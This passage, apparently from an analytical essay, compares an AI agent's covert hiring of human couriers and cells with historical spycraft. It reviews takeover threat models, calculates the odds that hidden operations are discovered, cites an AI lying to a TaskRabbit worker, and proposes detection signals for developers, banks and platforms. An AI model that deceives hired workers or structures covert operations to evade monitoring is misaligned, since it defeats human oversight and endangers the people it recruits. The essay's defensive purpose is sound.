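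A developer can also test an AI in ways that no interrogator can test a person. It can start a fresh copy of the same model, put it in a similar situation and see what it does, then repeat the test hundreds of times with small changes. But the fresh copy won't remember what another copy told a courier, and it may recognise that it is being tested.

### Instructions that stay on file

The instructions Jack King gave his recruits in a flat would have left no record if MI5 had not put a microphone there. An AI agent's instructions to a recruit normally leave copies with the company running the model, with the messaging service and on the recruit's phone.

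Stored messages can expose people the investigators weren't looking for. Cunliffe describes how a foreign recruiter known as "Feige" directed a Chinese man named Li for several years through the messaging service QQ. When the authorities examined Feige's conversations, they reportedly found about forty more suspected spies. The story comes from Chinese state media, which had an interest in frightening readers away from foreign contacts, but the method is plausible.

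Records are useful only if someone looks at them. Cunliffe cites an estimate, based on documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA looked at 0.00004% of the world's internet traffic. Mulligan expects AI to make searching records much easier because it can look for patterns in huge amounts of innocent data. But he notes that a surveillance system can't tell which of the many paper cups dropped in the street every day contains a message for a spy. It can, however, check every cup that a suspected intelligence officer drops. An AI agent's request for a delivery might likewise go unnoticed among thousands of similar ones until something else draws attention to the account.

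### More conversations, more complaints

According to SCSP's paper, AI could manage hundreds of conversations with possible recruits at once, which no human officer could do. MI5 needed a case officer for each double agent, partly to keep the agent's story consistent. An AI could search its old messages for the details, but it might fail to do so. Luna, for example, forgot its own attendance policy.

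An AI also needs fewer resources to recruit intermediaries. The KGB could spend two or three years finding a suitable recruiter in North Africa, whereas the abusive jobs on RentAHuman offered a median of $25 per worker.

But the more people an AI approaches, the more likely it is that somebody reports it. In an invented example, an AI contacts 1,000 strangers, of whom one in 50 accepts the job and one in 200 reports it. The AI gets about 20 recruits and five reports, and the chance of no report is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A handler who approached 20 carefully chosen people with the same reporting rate would have a 90% chance of no report, though he might recruit nobody.

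Five complaints might not end the operation, because police in five towns may file them separately. The danger to the AI depends largely on whether something connects them.

### Ten cells and one shared component

Another invented example shows how much a connection matters. An AI runs ten cells that don't know about one another, and each has a 5% chance of discovery in a given year. If discoveries are independent, the chance of losing at least one cell is

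1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The chance of losing all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose all ten cells receive their money from the same account, and anyone who discovers one cell can trace the account to the rest. The chance of a first discovery is still 40%, but that is now also the chance of losing everything. If investigators trace the account only some of the time, the results fall in between:

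| Chance that discovering a cell exposes the shared account | Chance of losing all ten in a year | Average number of cells lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 22% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 40% | 4.0 |

Over five years, the chance of losing all ten cells is about one in three million if they are independent, and 92% if discovering any one of them exposes the account and so the other cells. The CIA's websites for its agents failed much like the second case, because they shared code and had neighbouring addresses.

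An AI agent's operations may all share one component that is very hard to remove, the AI itself. If a developer finds one conversation in which its model misled a courier, it can search other conversations for the same behaviour and restrict every copy it runs. Police who arrest one handler usually can't search or restrict the rest of a spy service in this way. The developer has less of this advantage when the AI runs on someone else's machine.

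### Would an AI rely on people at all?

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines an AI far more capable than any person. It orders proteins over the internet, then bribes or persuades someone "who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix them, as a first step towards building microscopic machines that kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do at least what people can across most fields.) The person's part is short and looks like ordinary laboratory work. People have done brief, strange jobs for hidden principals before, so the history gives little reason to expect this step to fail. The argument depends much more on whether an AI could design such machines and make them work without many failed attempts.

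Karnofsky's argument doesn't require an AI cleverer than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If the copies cooperated against humanity, they could recruit helpers through deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. He also imagines people unwittingly helping to build robots that AIs could later take over. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile and cooperate, so his essay covers what they could do, not how likely they are to try.

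Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs would probably find somewhere safe before people could unplug the servers. He answers the objection that there would be warning signs by saying that revolutions have them too and still happen quickly. Both replies are reasonable for a world that already depends on huge numbers of AIs, but they are weaker for an early takeover attempt by a few AIs, which would have to stay secret for years while relying on helpers, any of whom could expose it.

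*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could gain power by helping "a portfolio of human proxies" take over a country, since Lenin and Bonaparte each took over one. The paper adds that an AI would probably find far quicker ways. Such a proxy would also be hard to control. A politician who won power with an AI's help would have an army and plans of his own, and might no longer want the help.

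Other writers doubt that an AI would choose a hidden conflict with people. *Against Coercion (2026)* argues that AIs need the electricity, chips and spare parts that human societies provide, so an AI that attacked those societies would endanger itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* models such cooperation mathematically and finds that it lasts only while the AI depends on people. After that, human cooperation is worth nothing to an AI in the model, however many AIs there are.

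The dependence argument is therefore strongest while an AI would still need to hire people for physical work. But it is an argument against open war, not against secretly hiring a courier. An employee who depends on his salary may still steal from the firm if he thinks nobody will notice. Dependence gives an AI a reason to avoid getting caught, which could make it either more honest or more careful to hide what it does.

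*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* proposes that an AI that could influence opinion but couldn't yet seize infrastructure safely would do best to win broad human support first and act directly only later. Its supporters would know they were helping an AI, though they might be wrong about its aims, so defenders who looked only for secret couriers would miss this strategy. The persuasion experiments give the strategy mixed support, because AI argued very effectively in the open but its effect on opinions had mostly faded months later.

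### Signals for defenders

The person doing the job knows the least about its purpose but is often the first to see something odd, like the driver who found the drones. A worker can ask who is legally responsible for the job and whether the client is an AI, but the AI may lie, as GPT-4 did to the TaskRabbit worker. It is safer to check with someone the client didn't suggest. A driver could find the receiving company's number himself and ask whether it is expecting wooden cabins.

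Workers also need to be able to report a suspicious job without ruining themselves. Krook proposes holding hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which means no proof of intent would be needed. This might make them more careful before accepting a job, but it might also silence someone who realises the truth halfway through, like the Iranian who never reported "Steve". Protecting people who come forward early would reduce that problem.

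A jobs platform can combine small oddities that different workers notice separately. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found identical templates posted from different accounts on RentAHuman. The site's servers also recorded whether each posting came through the website or a software channel, so the site could have shown workers which one was used. This would not reveal every AI, because software can operate an ordinary browser.

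Mehta and Deshkumar, who carried out that study, also tried seven simple rules for screening the text of postings. The rules flagged 52 of the 303, with only one false alarm. That result is probably too optimistic, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same postings by hand and did not test them on new ones. Rules based on wording would also have trouble with a well-split task, because an instruction such as "Drive this cabin to Chelyabinsk" contains nothing suspicious.

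A bank can notice a new account paying strangers in several towns without understanding the task, just as the Milan investigators could trace the CIA team without hearing its calls. It can also insist on knowing who owns the account. Small delivery firms make similar payments, so the pattern will often be innocent, and a bank would do better to ask questions first than to close every such account.

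The developer may be the only one able to compare what the AI told its user with what it told the worker. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) calls for "AI counterintelligence" to detect trusted systems that misuse their legitimate access. An AI with permission to send messages and spend money breaks no access rule when it hires a courier, so the developer has to look at what the AI uses that permission for. This is getting harder because several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

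Developers shouldn't try to settle a suspicion by relying on the AI's own account or on other copies of it. SOE made that mistake when it trusted its captured radios. Phoning the courier would be a better test. Keeping records for a long time also helps, because an old message can still expose a network, as one did in Berlin.

Each of these signals will produce many false alarms, but they are much more useful together. Suppose there are a million innocent hiring conversations and ten in which an AI is hiding its purpose. Suppose also that the signals are independent, and that each catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

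| Signals that all raise an alarm | Bad cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Chance that a flagged case is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Developer and bank | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
| Developer, bank and platform | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Real signals would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller. Combining them would also require companies to share information about innocent customers, which needs legal limits. But keeping every warning in a separate office is dangerous too, as the Englandspiel showed.
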